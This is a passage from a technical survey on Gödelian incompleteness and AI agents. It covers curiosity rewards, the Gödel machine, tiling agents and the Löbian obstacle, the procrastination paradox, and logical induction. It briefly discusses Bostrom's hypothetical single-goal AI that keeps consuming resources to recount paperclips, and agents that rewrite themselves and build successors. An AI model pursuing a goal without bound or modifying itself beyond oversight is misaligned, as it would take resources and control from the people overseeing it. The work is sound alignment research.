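Self-reference might even bring inquiry to an end. In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic study learners that revise their beliefs as the world changes. Using a language that can describe every process, including belief revision, they construct for any given process a belief that predicts its output in each state. When the process moves to a new state, the belief revises itself to fit. The learner can test such a belief but never has to give it up, because the belief already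 provides for every change the learner could observe. Pavlovic and Pavlovic expect automated learners to converge on beliefs like this. Their equations show only that such beliefs exist, but that is enough to show that self-reference doesn't always leave a learner with something further to find out.

### Agents with a motive to learn

Some theories of curiosity include a motive from the start. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for *learning progress*, the improvement in its predictions. For example, an agent might have three screens to watch. One always shows 0, one shows the results of coin tosses, and one repeats a complicated pattern. The agent soon predicts the first screen perfectly and has nothing more to gain from it. It also gains nothing from the second, where it is wrong half the time however long it watches. Its error falls only on the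 third, say from 50% to 10%, and it watches that screen until the error stops falling. An agent rewarded for its errors instead would watch the coin tosses forever, because it would keep making errors there.

Faced with a sentence its theory can't settle, this agent would behave much as it does with the coin tosses. A month of failed attempts to prove G leaves it no better at predicting anything, so it turns to something else. If learning progress explains curiosity, then curiosity keeps away from unprovable truths, unless working on them teaches the agent something along the way. (Schmidhuber later designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change worthwhile and ignores improvements whose value it can't prove.)

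Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied *knowledge-seeking agents*, whose only goal is to gain information about their environment. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a probability, and chooses the actions that it expects to teach it most about which one is correct. With eight equally likely hypotheses, it has three bits of information to gain, which it can get from three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. After that it has nothing left to learn, so it can continue forever only if it never runs out of hypotheses to test.

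Such an agent is an idealisation with unlimited computing power. It is uncertain about its surroundings, but not about what follows from its axioms, so it would be just as curious if every theory were complete. Incompleteness could matter to a different agent that counted each newly proved theorem as information, but its designer would have to reward it for proving theorems.

Liu and Schubert (2011), in *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, built an agent called ME, for "Motivated Explorer", that never stops planning. It lives in a small simulated world of places, roads and objects, most of which it knows little about. At each step it looks several actions ahead, adds up the rewards it expects, carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. Taking a drink is worth four times its level of thirst, and answering a user's yes-or-no question is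 worth 10. Its incomplete knowledge affects which plans it makes, since each step can reveal new opportunities. But it keeps planning because the rewards Liu and Schubert gave it never run out.

### Willard's question about the drive to prove theorems

The logician Dan Willard was puzzled by nearly the opposite problem of why people bother to reason if they can't establish that their own reasoning is consistent. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls it "clearly perplexing" that humans could motivate themselves to think without at least a tentative presumption of their own consistency. In the argument about curiosity, incompleteness motivates people to prove theorems, but here it could remove that motivation, because theorems from an inconsistent theory are worthless.

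Willard looked for theories that could contain this presumption. He added an axiom stating that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the theory's axioms, including this one. In most theories that makes the axioms inconsistent, much as Smullyan's visitor becomes inconsistent by believing in his own consistency. But Willard found exceptions among theories that assume unusually little about arithmetic. Some assume that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. These can consistently assert their own consistency for a restricted method of proof. Many of them can still prove everything PA proves of the form "every number has this checkable property", once the statement is suitably rephrased. Willard compares the added axiom to an almost instinctive faith and stresses that this is less than a full proof.

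But a reasoner can have a motive to prove theorems without such an axiom. Suppose a true theorem is worth 1 to it, a false one is worth nothing, and finding a proof costs 0.1. If its betting price for "what I prove is true" is 0.98, a proof is worth 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88 on average. Even at a price of 0.2, looking for proofs would be worthwhile. But if acting on a false theorem does as much harm as a flood at the lock, even a price of 0.98 is too low, and the reasoner should leave the theorem alone. Doubt about one's own reasoning can therefore remove the motive to reason, but only if mistakes are harmful enough.

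A betting price answers only part of Willard's question. It shows when proving theorems is worthwhile for an agent that already values them. An agent that is certain of its own consistency but doesn't care about theorems has no reason to prove any.

### Why an agent might never stop checking

An agent can also keep pursuing a goal because it is never certain of having achieved it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of an AI that has apparently met its goal of making a million paperclips. Its evidence comes through sensors that might be faulty, so it never gives probability 0 to having failed. If it cares about nothing else, it has a reason to keep counting, or to make more paperclips in case some are missing.

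How long the agent should keep checking depends on the resources each check uses. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent is 99% confident that it has succeeded. Each check finds and repairs half of the remaining failures, so the doubt falls from 0.01 to 0.005, then to 0.0025, and so on. A check is worth as much as it reduces the doubt.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain if checks are free | Gain if a check costs 0.001 |
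|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

If checks are free, the agent never stops, because each one brings a small gain. If each check costs 0.001, it stops after three, while still uncertain. Even if success were worth 1,000 at the same cost per check, the agent would stop after only 13 checks.

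Bostrom's example is the free case. An agent with only one goal has nothing else to do with its time and materials, so using them costs it nothing. If it has a second goal, every hour of recounting is an hour that it can't spend on that goal, and the checks have a price again. The endless checking therefore comes from permanent doubt together with free checks, and the doubt is about sensors and paperclips. An agent whose theory of arithmetic was complete would have the same doubt. (An agent that keeps postponing an action because waiting always looks slightly better has a different problem, which appears in the study of agents that trust their own future proofs.)

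### Doubts that checking cannot reduce

Incompleteness does leave a reasoner with a permanent doubt of another kind, about its own theory. Suppose the reasoner at the lock has proved that the lower gate is shut, but gives a probability of 0.01 to its theory being inconsistent. To be safe, it goes through the proof again. The proof is correct, so it passes. But it would have passed equally well if the theory were inconsistent, since an inconsistent theory has correct proofs of everything. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, its confidence in the theory is now

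0.99 × 1 / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.99,

exactly what it was before. The second check was worth nothing, and so is a third. Even if checks are free, the reasoner has no reason to make another, and if they have any cost at all it has a reason not to.

Searching for a contradiction is a better check, because an inconsistent theory could fail it. Suppose the reasoner gives these probabilities:

- 0.90 to its theory being sound;
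- 0.05 to its being consistent but unsound, like PA + ¬Con(PA);
- 0.05 to its being inconsistent.

As the search continues without finding a contradiction, the third possibility becomes less likely. But a consistent theory never produces a contradiction, whether it is sound or not, so the search can't distinguish the first possibility from the second. The reasoner's confidence that its theory is sound rises towards 0.90/0.95, about 0.947, but searching can't take it any higher. The remaining doubt therefore gives the reasoner no reason to keep searching. To reduce it, the reasoner would need another source of evidence, such as somebody who walks down to the lock and looks at the gate.

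A check is also worthless if its result wouldn't change what the agent does. Recounting paperclips can be useful because the agent can replace any that are missing. Looking for contradictions is useful only if finding one would lead the reasoner to do something different, such as adopt a weaker theory. So whether an agent should keep working on a doubt doesn't depend only on whether the doubt is permanent.

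### What would count against these explanations

The mathematical predictions don't depend on assuming a motive such as curiosity. A sound reasoner whose axioms include enough arithmetic and can be listed mechanically always leaves some truths unproved, and adding axioms by a mechanical rule doesn't change this. Observed behaviour can't count against a theorem, but at most can show that a particular person or machine isn't a reasoner of this kind.

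The claim that incompleteness *causes* curiosity, by contrast, predicts behaviour. One could test it by giving two programs, one using Presburger's axioms and the other using PA, the same reward for each new theorem. If incompleteness is the cause, the program with PA should keep exploring in a way that the other doesn't. If both explore when rewarded and stop once the reward is removed, incompleteness makes no difference. Ordinary theorem-proving programs are already evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since they can work from incomplete axioms and still stop as soon as they have proved what the user asked for.

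Liu and Schubert ran an experiment that comes close to the second half of this test. They raised the rewards ME expected from one particular goal and set most of its other expected rewards to zero. ME still had only partial knowledge of its world, but it now pursued that goal doggedly, missed opportunities it would otherwise have taken, and ended up with much less total reward. The experiment involved a single agent in a toy world, but the agent's behaviour changed with its rewards while its world stayed the same.

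Some behavior would also count against Schmidhuber's account and the checking argument. An agent that learns for the sake of progress should give up on an undecidable sentence after enough fruitless work. If it kept working at the same rate for years without learning anything, something other than learning progress would have to be driving it. An agent that checks because of doubt should check less when checking takes more effort, and should stop once it learns that the checks reveal nothing. If someone has been told that the light on an alarm panel is broken and always shows green, but still gets up five times a night to look at it, the chance that the light will settle the question can't be the reason.

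## 2003 to 2014: agents that must trust their own proofs in order to act

The reasoner at the lock opens a gate only after proving that it is safe. Suppose it can also replace its own program, and requires a proof before doing that too. It then has to prove something about how its replacement reasons. If the replacement reasons exactly as it does, Löb's theorem rules out the obvious proof.

### The Gödel machine

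The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*, starts with two subroutines. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the machine's own initial program, and whatever is known about the environment. It generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a proof, until it proves that making one of them now leads to a higher expected reward than leaving the program as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

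The machine compares a rewrite with keeping its present program, which includes continuing the search. If the present program would soon find a rewrite worth 10, a rewrite worth 7 doesn't pass the test. So a proof that a rewrite is better than keeping the present program also proves that it isn't worth waiting for another.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that incompleteness limits the machine. Even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, and one can construct environments in which it never proves that any rewrite is useful. He isn't worried, because without such a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people replace programs all the time without a proof, after trying the new version. His reply also works best if unprovable improvements are rare and contrived, but replacing an agent with a faster one of the same kind is an ordinary improvement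 that may be unprovable.

### Why an agent can't approve its equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Two other MIRI researchers, Fallenstein and Soares, give a compact version of the problem in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

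Their agent has a default action, such as keeping both gates shut. A component called the suggester, which the agent needn't trust, can propose another action together with a proof in a theory T that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

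Now the suggester proposes building a successor of the same design, with a theory T′ and a default at least as good as the agent's own. The agent tries to reason about the successor as we just reasoned about the agent:

1. The successor departs from its default only if T′ proves that the new action is at least as good.
2. Whatever T′ proves is true.
3. So the successor does at least as well as its default, and building it is at least as good as my own default.

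The agent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's program. Step 2 is a reflection principle for T′, and the agent needs it for every statement of the form "action a is at least as good as the default". If T′ is the agent's own theory T, then by Löb's theorem T proves the principle for an action only if it already proves that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent would have to prove this for every possible action, including opening both gates at once, so the successor's default would have to be the worst thing it could do.

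This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent could avoid it by working out exactly what the successor will do and proving that each action is good. But the usual reason for building a successor is that it will find things its builder can't. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a longer paper by Fallenstein and Soares, uses the name *Vingean reflection* for an agent's reasoning about such future versions of itself. The name comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do.

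The obstacle doesn't depend on the successor being more intelligent. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as building an identical successor, so this argument can't justify even that choice.

The Gödel machine has a further difficulty, because it must prove that a rewrite is *strictly* better than carrying on unchanged. If its theory is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might happen to use a contradiction to "prove" that it should switch to the best possible program, and carrying on would then turn out very well. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't use the usual argument to prove that any rewrite is better.

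Fallenstein and Soares show that one natural argument for a rewrite fails, but they don't show that the machine can never prove a rewrite useful. Critics dispute whether the obstacle is real. None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful.

### A chain of three successors

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus uniform reflection for T₀, the principle from Feferman's theorem. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

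Agent A uses T₃ and considers building agent B, which uses T₂. A can take step 2 of the argument because its axioms include reflection for T₂, so it builds B. A doesn't have to check B's successor separately, because building a successor is one of B's actions, and B needs a proof in T₂ for every action.

| Agent | Theory | What it can prove about its successor |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₃ | Whatever B proves in T₂ is true |
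| B | T₂ | Whatever C proves in T₁ is true |
| C | T₁ | Whatever D proves in T₀ is true |
| D | T₀ | Nothing of this kind, if the successor also uses T₀ |

D is still a capable mathematician, since ZFC is enough for nearly all mathematics, but it can't approve a faster copy of itself. It could approve an agent that uses PA to reason about numbers, because ZFC proves that PA is sound, but each successor would still rely on a weaker theory than its predecessor.

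An agent that starts higher in the sequence still runs out of rewrites, only later. An agent with T₇ gets seven. An agent whose theory combines all the finite stages could choose T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ for its successor, but that successor would have only a million rewrites left. These agents move down a sequence similar to the one Turing's reasoner climbed, losing an assumption at each step where his reasoner added one.

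The agents' builder makes all the bets at the start, so the agents don't have to make new ones on the way down the sequence. Adopting T₃ means taking as axioms that T₂, T₁ and T₀ are all sound. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can prove every theory in the sequence consistent by assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that this set exists.

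### "A, or A is provable"

The problem also appears when an agent doesn't delegate the power to act. Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes a machine that may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same theory to search for proofs. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows that A is provable (□A) but can't infer A from this. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Sometimes this is impossible, because the proof of A can be astronomically long while the proof that it exists is short.

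A natural rule solves both problems: if A licenses an action, so does □A. One can extend it to □□A, □□□A and so on. But suppose the machine proves only

A ∨ □A.

The rule doesn't allow the action, because a theory can prove "X or Y" without proving either one. Yet the action should be allowed, since either A is true, or A is provable and therefore true.

The machine's own consistency is an example. T can prove that if it is inconsistent, it proves Con, so T ⊢ Con ∨ □Con. But a sound T doesn't prove Con, □Con, □□Con or any later item in the series. Suppose the machine may open the upper gate only once it has established its own consistency. It can prove "I am consistent, or I can prove that I am", but the gate must still stay shut under this rule.

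Weaver also considers deleting every box from a sentence before deciding what it licenses. "A or □A" would become "A or A", which is just A. But PA proves □Con → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction. Without the boxes, this becomes Con → ⊥, which is false if PA is consistent.

Another problem involves statements about all numbers. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that every instance A(n) is provable. If n doesn't code such a proof, a calculation shows it, and if n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T can't prove "A(n) holds for every n", because that would be a proof of Con. Letting the agent act on □A doesn't help either, because T has proved only that each separate instance is provable.

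Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, written here as Assert(A), which means that A has a perfect rational justification. This is "justification" in a wider sense than a proof in T. The predicate obeys these laws, among others:

- A → Assert(A).
- Assert(A ∨ B) holds exactly when Assert(A) or Assert(B) does.
- If Assert(A(n)) holds for every n, then Assert("A(n) for every n") holds.

Weaver leaves out the converse of the first law, Assert(A) → A, because accepting it would mean accepting all justifications as sound at once, including any that relied on this converse. He also gives up the assumption that every sentence containing Assert is either true or false. These two omissions protect the system from a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". The machine can prove ¬L. With Assert(L) → L, it could also prove L, a contradiction. If it could assume that L is either assertible or not,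 it could prove that a contradiction is assertible.

One more axiom states that the theory's other axioms are all assertible. The machine can then consider an arbitrary proof, show line by line that each step preserves assertibility, and conclude that everything it can prove is assertible. Weaver adds the *box rule*, under which Assert(A) licenses any action that A licenses. The machine can now act on the disjunction A ∨ □A. It infers A ∨ Assert(A) and, since A implies Assert(A), concludes Assert(A), which licenses the action.

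The machine proves Assert(Con) in this way, but it still doesn't prove Con. The box rule lets it do everything that a proof of Con would license, so it acts on the assumption that it is consistent. In earlier examples a reasoner made this bet by adding an axiom, but here the bet is part of the rule for acting.

Whether the bet is safe depends on the original theory. Weaver proves that if that theory is sound, the machine never proves Assert(A) for a false statement of arithmetic A. Consistency isn't enough, because if the original theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), the machine proves Assert(0 = 1) and can then prove that every sentence is assertible. The box rule then licenses every action that any sentence could license.

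### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust causes a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button. It doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. Pressing is its default action. Suppose it trusts whatever its later self proves. It can then reason as follows:

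1. Pressing the button now is worth 1.
2. Waiting is worth whatever results from my later self's choice.
3. My later self will either press the button, which is worth 1, or wait because it has proved that waiting is worth at least 1.
4. Whatever my later self proves is true.
5. So waiting is worth at least 1, which is as good as pressing.

The agent may take any action it has proved to be at least as good as the default, so if its suggester proposes waiting, it waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again. It never presses the button, and the actual value of waiting is 0.

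Step 4 causes the trouble. When an agent and its later self have the same theory, this step is the reflection principle ruled out by Löb's theorem, and any theory that contained the principle in general would be inconsistent. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that the argument requires only enough trust in the later self's reasoning and doesn't depend on the details of formal proofs. They report that a probabilistic approach to self-trust runs into almost the same paradox.

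An agent that reasons in ordinary ZFC can't take step 4, so it can't use this argument to prove that waiting is acceptable, and it presses the button. The same limitation that keeps it from approving a copy of itself also keeps it from leaving the button to that copy. A good repair has to give an agent enough trust to build successors, but not so much that it can postpone its goal forever.

The paradox is closer to the opposite of endless goal pursuit than to an example of it. Bostrom's paperclip agent keeps counting because it isn't certain that it has succeeded, and it would stop if it were. The button agent could complete its goal with a single press, but it does nothing because it is certain that it will succeed. If it instead gave a probability of 0.01 to its later selves never pressing the button, waiting would be worth at most 0.99, and it would press now.

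Discounting future success would also remove the temptation to wait in this example. If success lost 1% of its value at each step, waiting could never be worth more than 0.99. But an agent whose theory contained its own reflection principle would still be unsafe, because its theory would be inconsistent and would therefore also prove that waiting is worth 1 and that flooding the lock is a good idea.

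### Trusting successors without end

Several repairs allow an endless chain of successors by limiting what each agent trusts. In Marcello's Waterfall, from the tiling agents paper, an agent trusts its later self to satisfy the goal. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a later review of these proposals, reports that this trust leads to the procrastination paradox and that a modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids it.

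Trust in consistency can indeed continue forever. In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. One can construct such a sequence from PA and a check on ZFC. Let Uₙ be PA plus this axiom:

If no number below n codes a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The theories refer to one another, which the diagonal lemma allows. If ZFC is consistent, Uₙ can prove case by case that no number below n encodes a contradiction, and therefore that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

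If ZFC is consistent, every theory in this chain is consistent, even though each depends on the next and there is no last one. Suppose U₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove this by checking the contradiction. But ZFC can also prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, then U₀ is consistent. If ZFC is inconsistent, the axiom's condition fails from some point on, so all later theories add nothing of substance to PA and are consistent. The theory just before that point adds to PA only the true statement that its successor is consistent, so it is consistent too, and the same holds all the way back to U₀. ZFC would therefore prove its own consistency, which by the second incompleteness theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. The same argument works for every Uₙ.

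An agent using Uₙ can trust a successor using Uₙ₊₁ about any claim that every number has a checkable property, because a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves no false claims of this form. "The lock does not flood at any time" has this form if the lock's behaviour is computable. "Someone presses the button at some time" doesn't, so the agent can't use this trust to justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares extend the trust to comparisons of total reward when later rewards count for less and less. An agent can check such a comparison up to any given step by assuming that all later steps give the maximum reward.

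The agents give up trust in claims of other forms. The construction above also works only if ZFC is consistent, which the agents can't prove. Each agent can check ZFC only as far as the next agent requires, so whoever builds the first agent must still bet that ZFC as a whole is consistent.

*Model polymorphism*, also from the tiling agents paper, lets all the agents use the same theory. A simplified version shows the idea. The theory has a name, κ, for a whole number that it doesn't specify, and this principle:

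If I can prove a statement about κ, and κ > 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

When κ = 0 the principle has no effect, so the theory's theorems are true. They are therefore also true when κ = 1, then when κ = 2, and so on. Löb's theorem does not make the theory inconsistent, because applying the principle to ⊥ gives only "if κ > 0, the theory is consistent", and the theory can't prove that κ > 0.

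Suppose an agent at time t acts only if it can prove that there will be no flood from t to t + κ. It considers building a copy that will act at t + 1. The copy will act only if it can prove that there will be no flood from t + 1 to t + 1 + κ. If κ > 0, what the copy proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ, so there will be no flood up to t + κ, which is what the agent needs. If κ = 0, the agent only has to show that building the copy causes no immediate flood. The agent can therefore approve the copy, and the copy can approve another in the same way, without any loss of strength.

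Now suppose the agent must prove that someone will press the button by time t + κ. If κ = 0, waiting breaks this rule, because the deadline is now. The agent can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, and it presses. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* also lists model polymorphism among the repairs that avoid the paradox.

In the simplified version, the agent gives up trust in statements that don't mention κ. If the copy proves that the lower gate is shut, the agent can infer only "if κ > 0, the lower gate is shut", which isn't enough for it to open the upper gate.

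Weaver uses similar numbers for successors that act. His theory contains an endless series of equations, κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but the equations create no contradiction because any proof uses only finitely many of them. Agent i may act once it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over, meaning that the goal has κᵢ copies of Assert in front of it. When an agent reasons about its successor, it gains one layer of Assert, and the equation linking their two numbers accounts for that layer. The agent therefore never derives the plain statement that it will achieve the goal. Weaver admits that his system is nonstandard, and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

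### Keeping part of the agent fixed

Weaver also suggests a simpler arrangement in which the second agent may think but not act, so it becomes a theorem-proving assistant and the box rule is enough. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting parts of its program off limits. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with research on tiling agents, similarly prefers research that assumes a fixed upper level in the learning algorithm while everything below it becomes very powerful. An agent that never replaces its proof checker doesn't have to approve a new one, but it also can't improve the checker, which the Gödel machine was free to do.

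Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because the universe is finite, AI systems can be defined using only finite sets, which avoids the mathematical problems of infinite sets. A claim about every possible situation would then cover a finite list, which a machine could in principle check case by case. For any realistic agent, the list would be far too long to check, so this wouldn't help it decide whether to build a successor. Because the ethical properties of AI systems are difficult to prove, Hibbard proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure.

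*A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a later post on the same problem, calls trust in oneself and one's successors "necessary but tricky". The strongest repairs lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. Fallenstein's sequence and model polymorphism avoid both, but only by limiting which of a successor's conclusions an agent can use. Fallenstein and Soares concluded in 2014 that no one had yet found a fully satisfying solution.

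Recent self-modifying systems mostly do without proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, for example, rewrites its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that progress in program verification and language models makes it once again worth requiring a proof for each self-modification. If such a proof concerns one particular change, and the program that checks it stays the same, the system doesn't need a general principle that whatever it proves is true.

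## 2010 to 2023: probabilities for one's own consistency

The Löbian obstacle arises because agents demand a proof that their own reasoning is reliable. An agent might settle for a high probability instead. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano notes that an agent certain of its own correctness ends up believing everything, and asks what happens to one that is only 99% confident.

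### An agent 99% sure of itself

Christiano imagines an agent whose decisions depend on a deduction engine, a program that proves mathematical statements. The agent wonders whether to replace the engine with a program that uses less energy but gives pseudo-random answers. It would like to establish that the engine is worth running. Suppose the agent has to choose between box A, which contains a nickel, and box B, which kills it. The engine is useful here if A is better whenever the engine proves that it is. This is a reflection principle, so by Löb's theorem the engine can't prove it without also proving that A is better.

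A commenter pointed out that the engine can at least prove that the pseudo-random program makes false statements, which it can't prove about itself. That may show that the engine is no worse than its replacement, but not that it is worth the extra energy.

Christiano then looks for a weaker form of self-trust. For a statement A, a time t and a probability p, let S₁ be "at time t, I believe A with probability p", and let S₂ be "S₁ holds, and A is true". The agent believes itself to be well calibrated about A if, for every p,

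P(S₂) = p × P(S₁).

When p = 1, P(S₂) = P(S₁), so the agent assigns zero probability to being certain of A when A is false. It is therefore certain that if it is certain of A, then A is true. Christiano thinks the steps in the proof of Löb's theorem would then make it certain of A, whatever A is.

Christiano's 99% version requires only that P(S₂) be between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01 times P(S₁). An agent with this attitude can allow for a 1% chance of being wrong about something it is certain of. Christiano did not know whether the attitude leads to contradictions or gives the agent enough reason to keep its engine running.

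The margin is also too wide for rare events. If the agent gives a lottery ticket one chance in ten million, the condition allows the true figure to be about 1%, which is 100,000 times higher. At the lock, where a flood means a loss of 100 and opening the gate gains 1, an error of 0.01 in the probability of a flood is enough to cancel the gain.

### Almost exact beliefs about one's own probabilities

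Self-reference can still cause problems for an agent that uses probabilities. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence W equivalent to "I assign W a probability below 0.3". Suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives W a probability below 0.3, W is true and the agent knows it, so it should be certain of W. If it gives W a probability of 0.3 or more, W is false and the agent knows that too, so it should give W a probability of 0. The agent therefore can't give W any probability that is consistent with what it knows.

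In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that the problem disappears if the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities is almost exact. They add a symbol P to the language of a theory. They then prove that some assignment of probabilities to all sentences obeys the usual rules, gives every theorem a probability of 1, and has this property for every sentence A:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

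This forces W to have a probability of exactly 0.3. If the probability were lower, the agent would be certain that it was lower, and therefore certain of W. If it were higher, the agent would be certain that it was higher, and therefore certain that W was false. At 0.3 neither argument applies, because every open interval that contains 0.3 also contains numbers on both sides of it. The agent is certain that its probability for W lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives a probability of 0.3 to the false claim that this probability is below 0.3.

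So the agent can't be sure of the exact values of its own probabilities. This is a minor limitation, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either. A more serious limitation is that the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but not how to compute one. The result also didn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because it didn't include an agent that could use such probabilities to approve a successor.

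### When a sure loss never arrives

To assign a probability to its own consistency, an agent also needs to know what that probability means. It could be a betting price, but a bet on consistency is settled only if someone finds a contradiction in the theory, so the agent can lose the bet but never collect winnings.

A ticket on "no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols" always settles by some fixed date, because only finitely many strings need checking. That date may be further off than anyone can wait, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about ten trillion strings of length 10 alone.

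This difference weakens the sure-loss argument for the rules of probability. Suppose an agent cares only about money it will receive. It pays 0.02 for a ticket on its own inconsistency but nothing for a ticket on its consistency, because that ticket never pays. The usual rules require the two prices to add up to 1. A bookmaker who tries to exploit the agent buys both tickets from it for a total of 0.02 and sells it a ticket on "consistent or inconsistent" for 1. The agent can prove that statement immediately, so it gets its 1 back. If its theory is inconsistent, the agent eventually has to pay the bookmaker 1. But if the theory is consistent, the agent keeps the 0.02, because nobody can ever show that the bookmaker's consistency ticket has won.

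The argument still works when the prices add up to too much. An agent who pays 0.9 and 0.2 for tickets on two incompatible statements spends 1.10 and gets back at most 1. So if some tickets never settle, the argument shows only that the prices of two incompatible statements must not add up to more than the price of "one or the other".

Even bets that settle raise a different difficulty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noting that a bookmaker can be sure of winning by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π and prices "it is a 7" at 0.1. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take the winning side of the bet. Only an agent that knew every logical truth would be safe from all such bookmakers, so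 the usual argument demands too much of any other agent.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, keeps the betting interpretation but restricts it to problems that a machine can decide, because a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation has no defined outcome. This excludes a sound reasoner's bet on its own consistency. He also argues that a single question has no interesting fair price, because the best price is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and some program has the right answer written into it. Instead, one can sensibly judge a method for pricing a whole class of questions with limited computing power.

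MacFie recalls an example from the 1951 lecture in which Gödel presented his disjunction. The example is the claim that for each n there is a digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th digits of π. Gödel said that the claim's probability converges towards 1 as one verifies it for larger n. The logician George Boolos later asked for which n the probability would exceed 0.999. The same question arises for a theory's consistency, where one can ask how much a billion proofs without a contradiction should raise the probability that the theory is consistent.

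Even for decidable problems, an agent can't be safe from every trader as fast as itself. MacFie cites a result about deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be made true. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any efficient way of setting prices lets some efficient trader make more than a fixed profit infinitely often.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weaken the sure-loss argument. They require an agent's prices to be safe only from efficient traders, and only in the long run. The agent may compute for longer than any of these traders.

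Their setup has three parts:

- A theorem prover for the theory T publishes more theorems every day.
- The agent publishes prices between 0 and 1 every day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise.
- Traders respond to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if it can work out its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

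A trader *exploits* the prices if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A value or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far don't rule out. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an agent exists for any theorem prover, and give an algorithm for it.

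Many properties follow from this single condition. The usual proof describes a trader that would profit if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy at 0.4, sell at 0.6 and repeat this forever. The limiting prices also obey the ordinary rules of probability.

The agent also learns to anticipate proofs. Suppose an efficient program writes out one theorem per day, but the proof of day n's theorem takes far longer than n days to find. The agent's price for that theorem still approaches 1 as n grows. If the price stayed too low, a trader could profit by buying a share each day and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

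### Finite consistency and full consistency

These theorems give different results for the two tickets on consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If T is consistent, the agent's day-n price for the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in T has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. The agent learns this pattern even though, by day n, it may not have had time to check proofs of that length or even to compute f(n).

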